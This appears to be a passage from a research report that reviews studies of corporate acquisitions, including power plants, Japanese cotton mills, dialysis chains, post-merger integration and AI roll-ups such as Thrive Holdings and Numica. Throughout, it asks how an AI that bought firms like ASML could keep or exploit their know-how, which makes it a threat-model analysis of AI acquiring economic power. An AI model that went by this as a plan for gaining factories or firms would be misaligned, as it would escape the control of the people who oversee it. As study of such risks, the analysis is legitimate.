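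Nelson and Winter asked how much it matters to a working plant which large corporation owns it. The deals that changed only the parent are nearly a direct test of this, and for fuel efficiency it seems to matter very little. The third-year estimate of −0.8% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so a loss of more than about 2.5% is unlikely. Efficiency was also 0.7% lower in the year before the sale, so the new parent may not have caused even the small dip in the first year. These results suggest that an AI could acquire a plant and keep it running with little loss of fuel efficiency, provided that it left the direct owner in charge.

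### What the new owners of power plants changed

The records suggest that new owners mostly ran the existing equipment better rather than buying better equipment. Capital spending did not rise, although the figures cover only a minority of plants. A large upgrade would also normally take more than five months and temporarily shut the plant. About three quarters of the gain came from burning less fuel at any given level of output. The rest came from steadier running, because a generator wastes fuel whenever it speeds up or slows down.

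The new owners saved fuel without neglecting the plants. Before the sale, breakdowns stopped or restricted a typical generator about 19% of the time. By the third year, that share had fallen by 6 percentage points and output had risen by 7%.

Within a year, 55% of the acquired plants got a new manager. But plants that changed managers without a sale became no more efficient, and acquired plants that kept their manager still improved a lot, so the buyers brought more than a capable manager. Demirer and Karaduman think the buyers brought know-how about operations and maintenance that their organisations had built up over time. They acknowledge that they cannot see inside the plants, and some of the improvement could have come from stricter supervision or from ending comfortable arrangements that the old owner had tolerated.

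Data on who bought from whom support this explanation. On average, buyers' other plants were 1.7% more efficient than sellers' other plants. Sellers tended to sell their weaker plants, which were about 3% less efficient than the ones they kept. After the sale, these plants caught up with the buyer's other plants. Recovery from a temporary slump probably does not explain the improvement, because the acquired generators had followed the same trend as the others for three years before the sale.

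Companies that bought plants repeatedly also achieved gains 5.8 percentage points larger than other buyers did. Gains were 3.9 points smaller when the buyer owned no fossil-fuel plants in the same regional market. About half of the deals involved such newcomers, which implies gains of very roughly 3% for them and 7% for buyers already established in the region. Many of the newcomers already ran plants elsewhere, so 3% is probably too high for a buyer that had never run one.

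### Japanese cotton mills

A buyer can also improve a factory without being better at the work on the factory floor. Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues (2015), in *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability*, studied Japanese cotton spinning from 1896 to 1920. Of the 78 mills operating in 1897, 49 changed owners at least once. The records list each mill's yarn output, operating days, and spindles and workers in use, so they show how much yarn it made for a given amount of machine time and labour.

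By this measure, mills that later became targets were on average no less productive than the mills of their future buyers. The newest targets were the most productive group, but they earned much less. In 1896–97, before the first takeover, future buyers made a profit of 27% on the capital their shareholders had paid in, while future targets made 16 to 19%.

The targets' main difficulty was selling their yarn. When demand was weak, the large trading houses bought only from producers they knew and trusted, rather than cutting prices. Other mills were left with unsold stock or sold to traders who might not pay, and these mills also stood idle more often. The newer targets ran for about 301 days a year and the buyers' mills for 324.

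| Acquired mills | Before purchase | First three years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output unsold or not yet paid for | 7.8% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Return on capital | 6.2% | 12.6% | 16.3% |
| Physical productivity while running | baseline | +4.5% | +13% |

The new managers reduced unsold stock, collected payment sooner and ran the machines for more of the year, which raised profits quickly. Productivity while the machines were running rose more slowly, and the gain in the first three years is only marginally significant. The long-run productivity gain was 13%, but it would have looked like 34% in ordinary business records, which show sales, staff and machines but not the days the machines ran. Most of that difference comes from idle time and little from prices.

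It may seem odd that better selling should improve spinning. Braguinsky and colleagues offer a simple model in which the two compete for a manager's time. Profit is

$$\pi = (\gamma - m)\left(p - \frac{2}{m\omega}\right)$$

where γ is the manager's effective time, m is the part spent on production, p is the price of yarn and ω is the quality of the machines. The mill sells γ − m units, and each unit costs 2/(mω) to make. A manager with good connections can sell the same amount in less time, which the model treats as having a larger γ. The most profitable choice of m is √(2γ/pω).

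Suppose that p is 1 and ω is 2. A manager with a γ of 4 spends 2 units of time on production and makes a profit of 1. One with a γ of 9 spends 3 units and makes a profit of 4. Because the better-connected manager can spend more time on production, physical productivity is also about 22% higher with the same machines. Nobody recorded how managers spent their time, so the model is only one possible explanation.

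The buyers were probably better at spinning too. The mills they bought had newer machines, which should have made them more productive than the buyers' own mills, but on average they were only about as productive. All five companies that bought mills repeatedly had ties to prominent traders and a chief engineer with a formal technical education. In 1898 only 18 of 76 firms had such an engineer.

Buying a mill also saved time, since a spinner who ordered new machines from abroad waited nearly 22 months for them on average. An AI in a hurry might save time the same way, though these buyers already knew how to run a mill.

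### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, normally in three sessions a week of three to four hours each. Large American dialysis chains have manuals that prescribe procedures for all their clinics, so much of what they bring to a clinic they buy is written down, whereas researchers have to infer what the buyers of the power plants and cotton mills brought. Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2020), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, followed nearly a million patients through more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by chains between 1998 and 2010.

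The clinics soon resembled their new owners. Doses of EPO, an anaemia drug, rose by 129%, and a patient's characteristics predicted their dose nearly twice as well as before. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most dialysis patients, paid for the drug by the unit. The clinics also replaced nurses with less skilled technicians, and each employee looked after about 12% more patients.

For Medicare and the patients, the results were mostly bad:

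- Patients were 4.2% more likely to be in hospital in a given month.
- The survival rate of new patients fell by between 1.3% and 2.9%, depending on how long after starting dialysis one measures it.
- New patients were 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list in their first year.
- Medicare paid 6.9% more per treatment.

One measure did improve: patients were 1.8% more likely to have enough waste filtered from their blood. A change in the type of patient is unlikely to explain the other changes, because Eliason and colleagues could often compare the same patient before and after the sale. Weaker competition doesn't explain them either, because the effects were similar where the purchase left the local market no more concentrated.

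The clinic takeovers are stronger evidence than the power plants that an acquirer can control how a firm works. The chains changed what staff did for patients, as well as getting more of what the clinics already did. Many nurses and doctors presumably disliked the changes, but the clinics kept running. An AI owner could probably also get people to follow a new manual. But the chains' instructions favoured what Medicare paid for, and patients did worse on several things it did not pay for. An AI that rewarded only the output it could measure might do similar damage without noticing.

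Part of the clinics' extra profit also came from the chains' large discounts on EPO rather than from know-how. Higher EPO doses account for just over half of the increase in profit, but an independent clinic without those discounts would have earned only 55% as much from the same doses.

### Results across many industries

Power plants and clinics have unusually good records. In *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, Blonigen and Pierce (2016) studied plants in a wide range of American manufacturing industries. They estimated productivity separately from the markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. They found that markups rose after takeovers, but found little evidence that takeovers affected plants' productivity.

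The average change in productivity was near zero, which gives little support to the expectation that new owners improve a typical factory. It is also evidence against a general erosion of routines, because widespread damage should have lowered average productivity. Some plants could still have had large gains and others large losses.

The reasons firms merge may also affect the average. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026) argue in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely to Deliver Them* that market power and efficiency gains will tend to be negatively correlated among the mergers firms propose, even if they are unrelated among all possible mergers. Firms only propose mergers they expect to be profitable, and a merger that lets them raise prices a lot can be profitable without making anything more efficient. Studies of completed mergers may therefore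 include many in which nobody tried very hard to improve the factory. An AI that wanted chips or robots, and did not care about the price it could charge for them, would have different reasons for buying.

*Measuring Merger Effects with Revenue Data* (Hess and Wang, 2025) reports more favourable results from 3,759 mergers in Spain between firms in the same industry. Within eight years, merged firms' sales from a given amount of inputs rose by about 4%. Markups rose by 5 to 6%, but most of that increase came from a few industries, especially health care. The productivity gains were widespread, so higher prices are unlikely to explain all of the 4%.

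Hess and Wang also show how easily company accounts can make a merger look harmful. Suppose a buyer turns inputs worth 100 into sales of 120, and its target turns inputs worth 50 into sales of 50. If they merge and nothing else changes, they turn 150 into 170. The ratio in the buyer's accounts falls from 1.20 to 1.13, or by almost 6%, although neither firm works any worse. Hess and Wang avoid this by adding the two firms' accounts together for the years before the merger as well. Without that correction, mergers appeared to reduce productivity in their data. However, their method can't show what happened to the target alone, so improvements in the buyer's operations could hide a decline in the firm it bought.

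### Preserving routines and replacing them

A factory may produce more after a takeover because its new owner kept its routines and added something useful, such as customers, or because the owner replaced some routines with better ones. The case for an AI taking over firms relies mainly on routines being preserved, because the AI is supposed to be buying know-how it lacks. But most of the gains in power plants and dialysis clinics seem to have come from buyers who already knew the trade and replaced existing routines. The cotton mills were a mixture, since their buyers brought connections to traders and probably better engineering.

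Replacing a firm's routines helps only if the buyer's are better, and sometimes not even then. NIHCM, an American health-research foundation, summarises a study in which patients' ratings of acquired hospitals fell from the 50th percentile to about the 41st within three years. Ratings fell mainly where the buyer's own ratings had been low, and highly rated buyers did not produce a matching improvement. Poor practices seem to have spread more easily than good ones in these hospitals, perhaps because cutting staff time is easier than teaching people to be attentive.

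An AI with no experience of running power plants could not do what the successful buyers did, at least not with its first purchase, but it would have several other options.

An AI that took over a power plant could leave its operations alone. Deals in which only the parent company changed suggest that a plant can keep working about as well as before, though no better. That would be enough for an AI that only needs the electricity.

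The AI could also buy a good operator first, like the buyers in the deals Demirer and Karaduman studied, and use that company to improve others. Demirer and Karaduman found no change in efficiency at the buyers' existing plants after an acquisition, so helping a new plant does not seem to have harmed the old ones. This approach needs an industry in which some firms are much better than others, such as electricity generation. Generators in the top tenth are at least 60% more efficient than those in the bottom tenth, even after allowing for age, fuel, technology and equipment maker. The approach would not work for ASML, which has no weaker rival for its staff to improve.

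A third possibility is that the AI could work out better routines from public knowledge. Plant managers hold an annual conference on fuel efficiency, and several companies sell software for monitoring it. The large differences between generators suggest that publishing good methods does not get people to use them. Demirer and Karaduman quote a report from the 2015 conference, according to which years of talk about efficiency had done little to change maintenance and operations. An AI that could watch every gauge all day and follow up each fault might do much better than a distracted manager. But Demirer and Karaduman also cite an account of plant operators in which one manager compared balancing the controls to playing the piano. If that skill distinguishes the best plants, the AI would have to learn it from the operators or by experiment. None of these studies includes a buyer that invented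 its methods after the purchase, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

### Why other firms might do worse

The best evidence comes from industries with standardised products. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, cotton yarn varies mainly in thickness, and dialysis follows much the same steps in every clinic. A buyer with ten plants can therefore be fairly confident that what worked in nine of them will work in the tenth. The buyer of a firm that makes something unique lacks that experience, and using another company's manual might do more harm than good.

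These businesses also depend heavily on equipment. If a third of the staff left a power plant, the new owner would still have the turbines and could bring in operators from its other plants. The same loss at a laboratory would take away much of what the buyer had paid for. None of the power-plant, cotton or dialysis results shows how many of the original workers stayed. Demirer and Karaduman have annual staff numbers for a small group of generators, and these were about 28% lower in the first year after the sale than two years before it. Much of that fall came before the purchase, and the numbers had recovered by the third year, though many of the staff could have been new. These plants may have kept their efficiency because their staff stayed or because operators were easy to replace, and an AI buying a chip factory would need to know which.

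The main results of two of the studies could also have missed a short disruption. Braguinsky and colleagues left out the year in which each mill was purchased, because they could not divide that year's results between the old owner and the new one. Eliason and colleagues dropped the twelve months around each clinic's sale. Only the power-plant study tracks output closely enough to show a few bad months, and it found no clear sign of them. Such a period would matter much more to an AI that needed a factory for only a year than it did to these owners.

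Finally, buyers choose their targets. Demirer and Karaduman found that purchases of minority stakes, which do not transfer control, had no effect on efficiency, and Braguinsky and colleagues found no obvious trends in the relative performance of the mills they studied before the sale. These results make it more likely that the new owners caused the gains. But the same owners might not have improved a plant picked at random, because a company that sees no way to improve a plant is less likely to bid for it.

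The power-plant buyers mostly acquired underperforming plants, where there was a lot to improve and little to spoil. An AI that wanted know-how would instead look for the firm with the best routines in its industry, the one other companies would like to copy. Such a firm has less room for improvement, and a new owner's changes are more likely to make it worse.

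## Surveys and case studies of leaving an acquired firm alone

If a new owner's changes damage a good firm, an AI could buy the firm, change nothing, keep the managers and collect the output. Some evidence supports this approach. Kim found fewer excess departures where the acquirer kept a startup separate, and power plants lost little or no fuel efficiency when only their parent company changed. But acquirers may leave alone the firms that are already doing well, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the sale itself and how much from the new owner's changes.

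### Two questions for an acquirer

Most research on this choice starts from *Managing Acquisitions*, a 1991 book by Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison. The first factor in their framework is how much the two firms must depend on each other, for example by sharing equipment or teaching each other skills, for the purchase to be worthwhile. The second is how much autonomy the target needs to keep the abilities that made it worth buying.

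| | Target needs little autonomy | Target needs much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Firms need little from each other | Holding: the acquirer owns the target but combines nothing | Preservation: the acquirer protects the target from interference |
| Firms need much from each other | Absorption: the target becomes part of the acquirer | Symbiosis: the firms work closely together while the target keeps control of its own affairs |

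An AI that wanted a chip factory to keep making the same chips would choose preservation. It would need symbiosis if it wanted the factory's engineers to develop a new chip with the AI's own designers.

Haspeslagh and Jemison worked from only seven acquisitions, and had no example of holding. A later survey, *New Integration Strategies for Post-Acquisition Management*, gives a better idea of what owners do. Angwin and Meadows sent questionnaires to the executives in charge of 232 British companies that other British companies had bought two years earlier. The seventy who replied rated, from 1 to 5, their firm's autonomy and how much knowledge and how many staff had moved between it and its buyer. They also ticked off the changes made since the sale. Angwin and Meadows then grouped firms with similar scores for autonomy and knowledge transfer.

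| Group | Firms | Autonomy | Knowledge shared | Staff moved | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 11 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Preservation | 10 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 13 |
| Symbiosis | 14 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 24 |
| In between | 28 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 25 |
| Intensive care | 7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28 |

Angwin and Meadows replace the term "holding" with "intensive care". The owners in this category cut spending, removed managers and imposed strict financial controls, whereas "holding" suggests an owner who waits. Their acquired firms had been short of cash before the sale, as had many of the absorbed firms. Some of the damage that people attribute to integration may therefore come from financial trouble, which would have forced cuts under any owner.

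Even the preserved firms went through about 13 changes, including three or four to their finances and about as many to personnel. Firms in the symbiosis group reported the same autonomy as the preserved firms, with nearly twice as many changes. Executives evidently report a lot of autonomy even when the owner has intervened, so research on "autonomous" targets is mostly about owners who intervened selectively. Each firm's ratings are also one person's impression, and about half of these raters had not been running the firm before the sale.

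### What a firm knows and what it does

The drawbacks of integration are clearer in research on technology firms. *What they know vs. what they do* (Puranam and Srikanth, 2007) examined 97 purchases of small technology firms by 43 larger ones. Integration helped the acquirer use the target's existing knowledge in its own inventions, but made the target less useful as an independent source of further inventions. More experienced acquirers did less of this damage, though they benefited no more from the improved coordination.

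An AI that wanted to learn how a laboratory had solved a particular problem might therefore gain by merging the laboratory into the team that needed the answer. If it wanted the laboratory to go on solving problems, it should keep the laboratory separate. An AI that planned to learn the work and then replace the staff might accept the harm to the laboratory's future output, at the risk that output would fall well before the AI was ready to take over.

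The damage also depends on timing. *Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) measured success by whether acquired technology firms brought out new products. Integration made this less likely for targets that had never launched a product before the sale, and for all targets immediately after it. The effects disappeared as the firms went on to later products. A firm still working on its first product presumably depends most on informal habits, whereas one with a product on the market has settled more of its questions and can explain the answers to others.

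A summary of the study from Penn State is more favourable to integration, reporting that immediate integration slows the target's innovation at first but improves it later. It advises against integrating gradually, and especially against ending a target's autonomy while its staff are doing their most exploratory work. For an AI that needed a firm for only a year, the early loss would probably matter more than the later gain.

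### Shared understanding as a substitute for integration

Acquirers often integrate the firms they buy, even though they know integration is disruptive. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2009) explains this by the need for coordination, in which people anticipate what others will do and adjust to it. This is easier within a single unit, where people follow the same procedures and answer to the same boss. But merging units takes away the target's autonomy, which can weaken its staff's motivation and disrupt their routines.

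Merging is more beneficial when the two firms' work is more interdependent, but the harm from disruption does not directly depend on this. A target that makes a component of the acquirer's product needs much more coordination than one that makes a complete product of its own, because a change in the component may require changes elsewhere in the acquirer's product.

People can also coordinate without a merger if they have enough common ground, which is knowledge that they share and know that they share. Two engineers who have worked on the same kind of circuit can often guess what the other will need. A simple version of the argument is that merging pays if

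$$b(1-g) > d$$

where b is the value of full coordination, g is the share of it that common ground already provides, and d is the cost of disruption.

Suppose that merging an acquired firm into the acquirer loses 30 units of value through disruption, and that the coordination gained is worth 50 if the firm makes a component and 10 if it makes a complete product. Without common ground, merging yields a net gain of 20 for the component firm and a net loss of 20 for the other. If common ground already provides half of the coordination, merging adds only 25 for the component firm, which is less than the 30 lost to disruption, so the acquirer should leave both firms separate.

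Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri tested this on 207 acquisitions by 49 makers of computer and communications hardware. The targets were small, averaging 93 employees. A target counted as integrated if it had disappeared from an annual directory of technology businesses by the year after the sale, and about half had. Computer scientists read press coverage of each deal and judged whether the target's technology was a component or a complete product. The measure of common ground was the share of the target's patent categories in which the acquirer had also recently patented.

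Acquirers were more likely to integrate component makers than makers of complete products, and this difference shrank as common ground increased. Both results are statistically significant and hold after allowing for the size, age and apparent quality of the target. But the study measured what acquirers chose, not how the firms performed afterwards, so it supports the theory only if acquirers usually choose well. Its use of patents to measure common ground is also rough, because a target with no patents scored zero no matter how well its engineers knew the acquirer's technology.

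By this reasoning, ASML would be a good firm to keep separate if the AI only wanted its standard machines. ASML's own purchase of Cymer was different, because a light source is a component that has to work with the rest of the machine.

### Mixing inventors from both firms

An acquirer can also keep the target separate but put some of its people on joint projects. Chen, Hsu and Zvilichovsky (2022), in *Inventor Commingling and Innovation in Technology Startup Acquisitions*, looked for patents whose inventors came from both firms. Of 6,478 acquired firms, 717 had at least one such patent, and only 2.4% of the patents in the study had mixed teams.

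Targets with a higher mixed share produced more patents after the sale. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 21.5% more patents if the target was otherwise separate and 16.4% more if it was fully integrated. The corresponding increases in later citations of the patents were 18.8% and 12.5%. Integration by itself generally went with less innovation. The researchers measured integration by the share of the target's new patents registered in the acquirer's name, which may reflect how the lawyers divided the work more than who ran the laboratory.

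Mixed teams might produce more only because managers put the best inventors on them. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues used the opening and closing of direct flights between the firms' research sites, which make joint work easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the inventors. Output still rose with mixing. This is fairly good evidence that mixing caused the increase, though direct flights also make it easier for the acquirer's managers to visit, and airlines tend to add flights to places that are growing.

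Chen and colleagues also followed inventors at targets that had worked with their acquirer before the sale. One standard deviation more joint work was associated with 5.8% more patents before the purchase and 7.9% more after it. They attribute the difference to common ownership, because two independent firms must agree in a contract who supplies what, while one owner can reassign people as the project changes. This fits Grossman and Hart's theory, but the difference is small. An AI that could get a firm to collaborate under contract might obtain much of the benefit without buying the firm.

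The gains from mixing may be larger for unusual inventions. Li and Wang (2023), in *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, studied 942 American deals. Over five years, inventors on mixed teams had 0.25 more patents that combined knowledge in unprecedented ways than other inventors, who averaged about 0.14. Li and Wang think the teams pass on tacit knowledge, because merely reading the other firm's patents does not seem to explain the results.

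But they also found that the target's inventors were more likely to join mixed teams if they were already productive and well connected, or if their main collaborators had not stayed with the merged firm. Some mixed teams therefore replaced teams that the takeover had broken up. The acquirer's inventors gained more than the target's.

These results seem to conflict with Weber and Camerer's experiment, in which mixing two pairs of students slowed them down. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The students had to keep doing the same thing quickly, so a second set of picture names hindered them, while an inventor may benefit from a colleague with unfamiliar habits. Chen and colleagues borrow Nelson and Winter's comparison with biology and describe mixed teams as a way of making routines mutate. That could be useful in a research laboratory, but an AI would have good reason to avoid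 changing production routines in a chip factory that already runs well.

Joint work may also distract the acquirer's people. Chattopadhyay, Karim and Capron (2026) studied 334 pharmaceutical acquisitions in *Acquiring Firm Inventors' Performance* and found that the acquirers' inventors generally performed worse afterwards. Among those who kept patenting, performance fell less for specialists when the target's technology was close to their own, and less for people with broader knowledge when it was distant. An AI with no human researchers of its own would avoid this problem on its first purchase, but would face it if it then asked one acquired laboratory to help another.

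### Hybritech under Eli Lilly

In 1986, Eli Lilly paid more than $300 million for Hybritech, a leading maker of antibody-based medical tests. Hybritech kept its name and its San Diego site as a subsidiary within Lilly's medical devices and diagnostics business, so it would have looked fairly separate on an organisation chart.

Hybritech's managers left anyway. Howard Greene, its former chief executive, helped found Amylin, a developer of diabetes drugs, in 1987. In 1988 three other former employees founded Biosite, which made diagnostic tests and so competed more directly with Hybritech. Lilly sold Hybritech to Beckman Instruments, another maker of diagnostic equipment, about ten years after buying it.

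Kim's explanation is a clash of cultures. Former employees have described Hybritech becoming slower and more formal under Lilly, which suggests that a target can keep its location and legal identity and still lose control over how it works. But the sale had also made several managers rich, at a time when investors were eager to back new biotechnology firms in San Diego. Some of those managers would probably have left even if Lilly had added no formal procedures.

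Hybritech also kept operating after Lilly bought it. In 1994, eight years after the purchase, American regulators approved its blood test for prostate-specific antigen as an aid to detecting prostate cancer. Lilly seems to have kept much of the organisation that made and improved existing tests, but lost many of the people who would have started something new. An AI that wanted only the tests might have considered the purchase much less of a failure.

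### Volvo Cars under Geely

The Chinese carmaker Geely agreed to buy Volvo Cars from Ford for $1.8 billion in March 2010 and took it over that August. Geely had much less experience than Volvo in designing expensive cars, so this is one of the closest human precedents for an AI buying know-how it lacks. Geely kept Volvo's headquarters and main development work in Gothenburg and ran the two carmakers separately.

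Volvo's sales fell from about 458,000 cars in 2007 to 335,000 in 2009, during the financial crisis, then rose to 503,000 in 2015 and 705,000 in 2019. Part of the early growth came from the end of the recession, so 2007 is a fairer starting point than 2009. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that Volvo lost its ability to make cars.

Geely did not leave Volvo entirely alone, though. The previous chief executive went back to Ford, and the new one came from Volkswagen. Volvo opened factories in China, which became one of its largest markets, and spent heavily on its own engines and on a new set of shared parts for its larger cars. The sale also gave Volvo more autonomy in one respect, because under Ford it had shared many parts and engines with Ford's other brands. Some of its success may come from leaving an owner that had integrated it.

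Separation limited what Geely could get for its own cars. In 2013 it opened an engineering centre in Gothenburg to develop technology for both companies. The centre produced a common set of parts for smaller cars, which Volvo used for the XC40 and Geely used for its new brand, Lynk & Co. Much like the mixed teams of inventors, the centre let the firms share know-how without merging. Geely proposed a full merger in 2020, but the companies dropped the plan a year later in favour of closer cooperation, which included combining their engine operations.

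Besides the owners' behaviour, the two cases differ in the options staff had if they left. An engineer in Gothenburg who wanted to keep designing cars had few other employers nearby, while Hybritech's managers could raise money and start a firm in the same area. Two cases cannot show how much this mattered, but the difference fits the expectation that a factory's staff are easier to keep than a startup's.

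### What an owner gives up by changing nothing

An owner who leaves a firm entirely alone can expect to keep most of its routines but gets only what they already produce. That may be enough if the firm is a power plant. An AI that bought ASML and left its routines unchanged could send the machines to its own factories instead of to other customers, which might be valuable, but ASML would still make them at about the same rate as before.

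To get more machines, the AI would have to expand the factories and persuade suppliers to do the same. To get a different kind of machine, it would have to tell the engineers what it wanted and respond to what they found. Each step requires more coordination. Geely's history suggests that an owner can take such steps in particular areas and leave the rest of the firm unchanged, but Geely had a decade to do so.

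The AI could also divide the firm according to what it needed from each part. It might leave the existing production line alone, assign a few experienced people to a joint project, and build a second line for the new product. This would protect the old routines from most changes, but the old line would still lose the people assigned to the project, probably the ones it could least spare.

### Could a more attentive owner avoid the choice?

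The evidence comes from human owners, who have limited time. They often merge units because they can't follow both closely enough to coordinate them, or because they have promised shareholders savings. An AI might have neither reason to merge them. It could read both firms' messages and records, notice when a change in one would cause trouble in the other, and tell the right people. It could also afford to leave each firm its own payroll department. Such an owner might get the benefits of integration without the disruption.

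Angwin and Meadows's survey gives this some support. Firms that had exchanged more staff or equipment with their owner reported less autonomy (correlations of −0.45 and −0.35), but autonomy had almost no relation to how much knowledge the firms shared (−0.06). If moving people and machines is what intrudes on a firm, an AI that passed on information and moved nobody might do little harm. With 70 firms, however, the true correlation for knowledge could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.2. The AI might also need to install copies of itself throughout the target, and the staff could experience these much as they would managers sent from headquarters.

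The point about savings is stronger. Many of the harshest interventions in the survey were attempts to rescue firms that were losing money. An AI that bought a healthy firm for its output would have no reason to cut the firm's research budget to meet a quarterly target. But Geely intervened in Volvo mainly to sell more cars in China and to use Volvo's skills elsewhere, rather than to save money. An AI with ambitious plans for a factory would have similar reasons to interfere.

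Attention alone does not create common ground either. An AI that has read every document an engineer has written may be able to predict the engineer, but the engineer still can't predict the AI unless it behaves consistently and explains itself in terms the staff already use. Common ground also doesn't settle disputes between people who want different things. If two laboratories each want the other to adapt its design, somebody has to decide, and the laboratory that loses has less autonomy than before.

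Close attention could even make things worse. A busy owner overlooks most of what happens in a subsidiary, and the staff can rely on that. In Nelson and Winter's example, an office where little work gets done before 9:30 can carry on that way as long as nobody at headquarters knows. An AI would know within a day, and though it might decide to do nothing, by Grossman and Hart's argument it could not commit itself to this. The staff would have to trust it to keep ignoring most lapses even though it saw them all.

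An owner has to keep deciding whether to leave an acquired firm alone. *The Dynamics of Organizational Autonomy*, a 21-year study of the sports-car maker Lamborghini and its German parent Audi, describes how Lamborghini's autonomy rose and fell as Audi tried to reduce it and Lamborghini tried to extend it. An AI would also be tempted to reduce a firm's autonomy each time it saw something it could improve, and it would see far more of these opportunities than Audi's managers did.

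## Companies bought to be run with AI

Since 2025, several companies have begun buying ordinary firms to reorganise their work around AI. People still choose the targets and negotiate the price, so none of these purchases is a takeover by an AI. The buyers want the firms' customers and usually some of the staff, but plan to hand much of the daily work to software. Most of the buyers are AI roll-ups, which buy many small firms in one trade. Skyfall AI has gone further and put AI agents in charge of the businesses it bought.

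### Accounting firms and help desks

Thrive Holdings is an offshoot of Thrive Capital, an American venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses and had raised over $3 billion. Its accounting arm, Current, had more than 50 firms and over 2,000 professionals, or about 40 per firm. Its IT arm, Shield, had about 20 companies. *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Thrive Holdings put $100 million into Shield in early 2026. Shield uses AI for jobs such as resolving support tickets.

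Thrive typically buys controlling stakes in companies that have already bought smaller firms, and the owners keep a meaningful share of the equity, according to PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* (2026). Grossman and Hart's argument implies that a manager who has sold the whole firm may put less effort into running it, and that keeping some shares reduces this problem. Ordinary accountants and technicians have no such stake unless Thrive gives them one.

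In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had taken a stake in Thrive Holdings and would place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive's companies. OpenAI chose to start with accounting and IT services because the work there is high-volume and follows rules. Such work is much easier to put into words than photocopier repair, so success would be only weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

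The partners also hope to learn from the firms. Joshua Kushner, who runs both Thrive companies, said in the same announcement that the acquired businesses would supply expertise and real-world data to help improve AI models on specific tasks. If one accountant teaches the software something, Current could use it in more than 50 firms, just as the AI could use the engineer Ben's knowledge in twenty factories. Current could therefore probably afford to reward accountants for correcting the software.

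### General Catalyst's programme

General Catalyst, another American venture capital firm, has set aside about $1.5 billion for what it calls its creation strategy. It helps start companies that each write AI software for one trade and then buy established firms in that trade, along with their customers. One of these companies, Titan, piloted its software with IT service providers before buying one called RFA. Titan says the software could automate 38% of a provider's typical tasks.

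Running pilots first seems sensible. A pilot shows the buyer what its own software can do. Barney considers this sort of private information useful, and the pilot may also protect the buyer from the winner's curse that Feiler and Camerer describe. But a pilot cannot show how staff will behave once the software company owns their firm.

General Catalyst has also backed Dwelly, a London company that buys rental agencies and moves them onto a single AI platform for tenant screening, rent collection and maintenance. According to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026), Dwelly manages more than 15,000 properties and says that one property manager can now oversee more than 300, up from about 100. At those rates, 15,000 properties would need 50 managers instead of 150. Dwelly could keep all 150 if it tripled the number of properties, but if it did so by buying more agencies, it would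 also take on their managers.

### Accountants who want to retire

Numica, a New York startup, buys small accounting practices from owners who are ready to retire. *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a purchase works. Numica started in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had bought seven practices with about 6,000 clients. It had just raised $21 million in equity and debt, mostly to buy more practices.

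On the first day, Numica takes over billing, hiring and the computer systems. It keeps the staff accountants who already deal with clients. Owners can stay on part-time for up to four years to look after their longest-standing clients, and Numica's chief executive, Slava Orekoff, says most do. The software classifies each transaction, draws up the accounts and prepares tax filings. Accountants check its output, handle unusual cases and talk to clients, and a state-licensed certified public accountant (CPA) still reviews and signs the final work. Orekoff says the software covered about 75% of the firms' workflows in its first year.

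Numica buys from very willing sellers. Orekoff estimates that baby boomers who will retire within five to seven years own roughly half of America's 87,000 small accounting firms. Fewer young people are replacing them. American universities awarded 6.6% fewer accounting degrees in 2023–24 than the year before. Without a buyer, some of these practices would presumably have closed, and their know-how would have disappeared. Referrals from accountants who have sold are now Numica's largest source of deals, so it has a strong reason to treat sellers well. An AI trying to acquire ASML would not find a similar group of retiring owners ready to sell.

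The four-year handover is a practical way to transfer know-how that nobody wrote down. A long-serving accountant may know which restaurant owner always forgets a cash account, much as a Xerox technician knew which customer loaded paper the wrong way up. Kim found fewer excess departures at startups whose founders stayed, which also favours the arrangement. But Numica's founders will all leave eventually, and by then the other accountants or the software must have learned what the owner knew.

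Clients are told when their firm is sold, and many states require their consent, but Numica generally does not tell them that AI does much of the work. Orekoff compares using AI to using a calculator or Excel, and concedes that some clients might leave if they knew. So clients who stay have not necessarily accepted the use of AI.

### What the roll-ups keep

| Buyer | Keeps | Gives to software |
|---|---|---|
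| Thrive Holdings | Clients, practitioners, former owners with some of the equity | Data entry for tax returns, parts of IT support |
| Dwelly | Managed properties, with fewer managers for each | Tenant screening, rent collection, maintenance requests |
| Numica | Clients, staff accountants, a licensed accountant to sign, part-time former owners | Bookkeeping and draft tax filings |

The roll-ups mostly keep customers' trust, licences and people who can handle unusual cases, which are the hardest things to build quickly. They replace routines they think they can do better, as the power-plant buyers did. Orekoff says accounting consists of thousands of small, well-documented tasks. If so, Numica could have learned most of them without buying a firm, and it is paying mainly for the clients.

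This makes the roll-ups poor evidence on whether an AI can use know-how it lacks, but better evidence on whether a firm keeps working as software takes over its tasks one by one. Judging that would require data on how many staff and clients stay, how good the work is, and what it costs.

### Company figures

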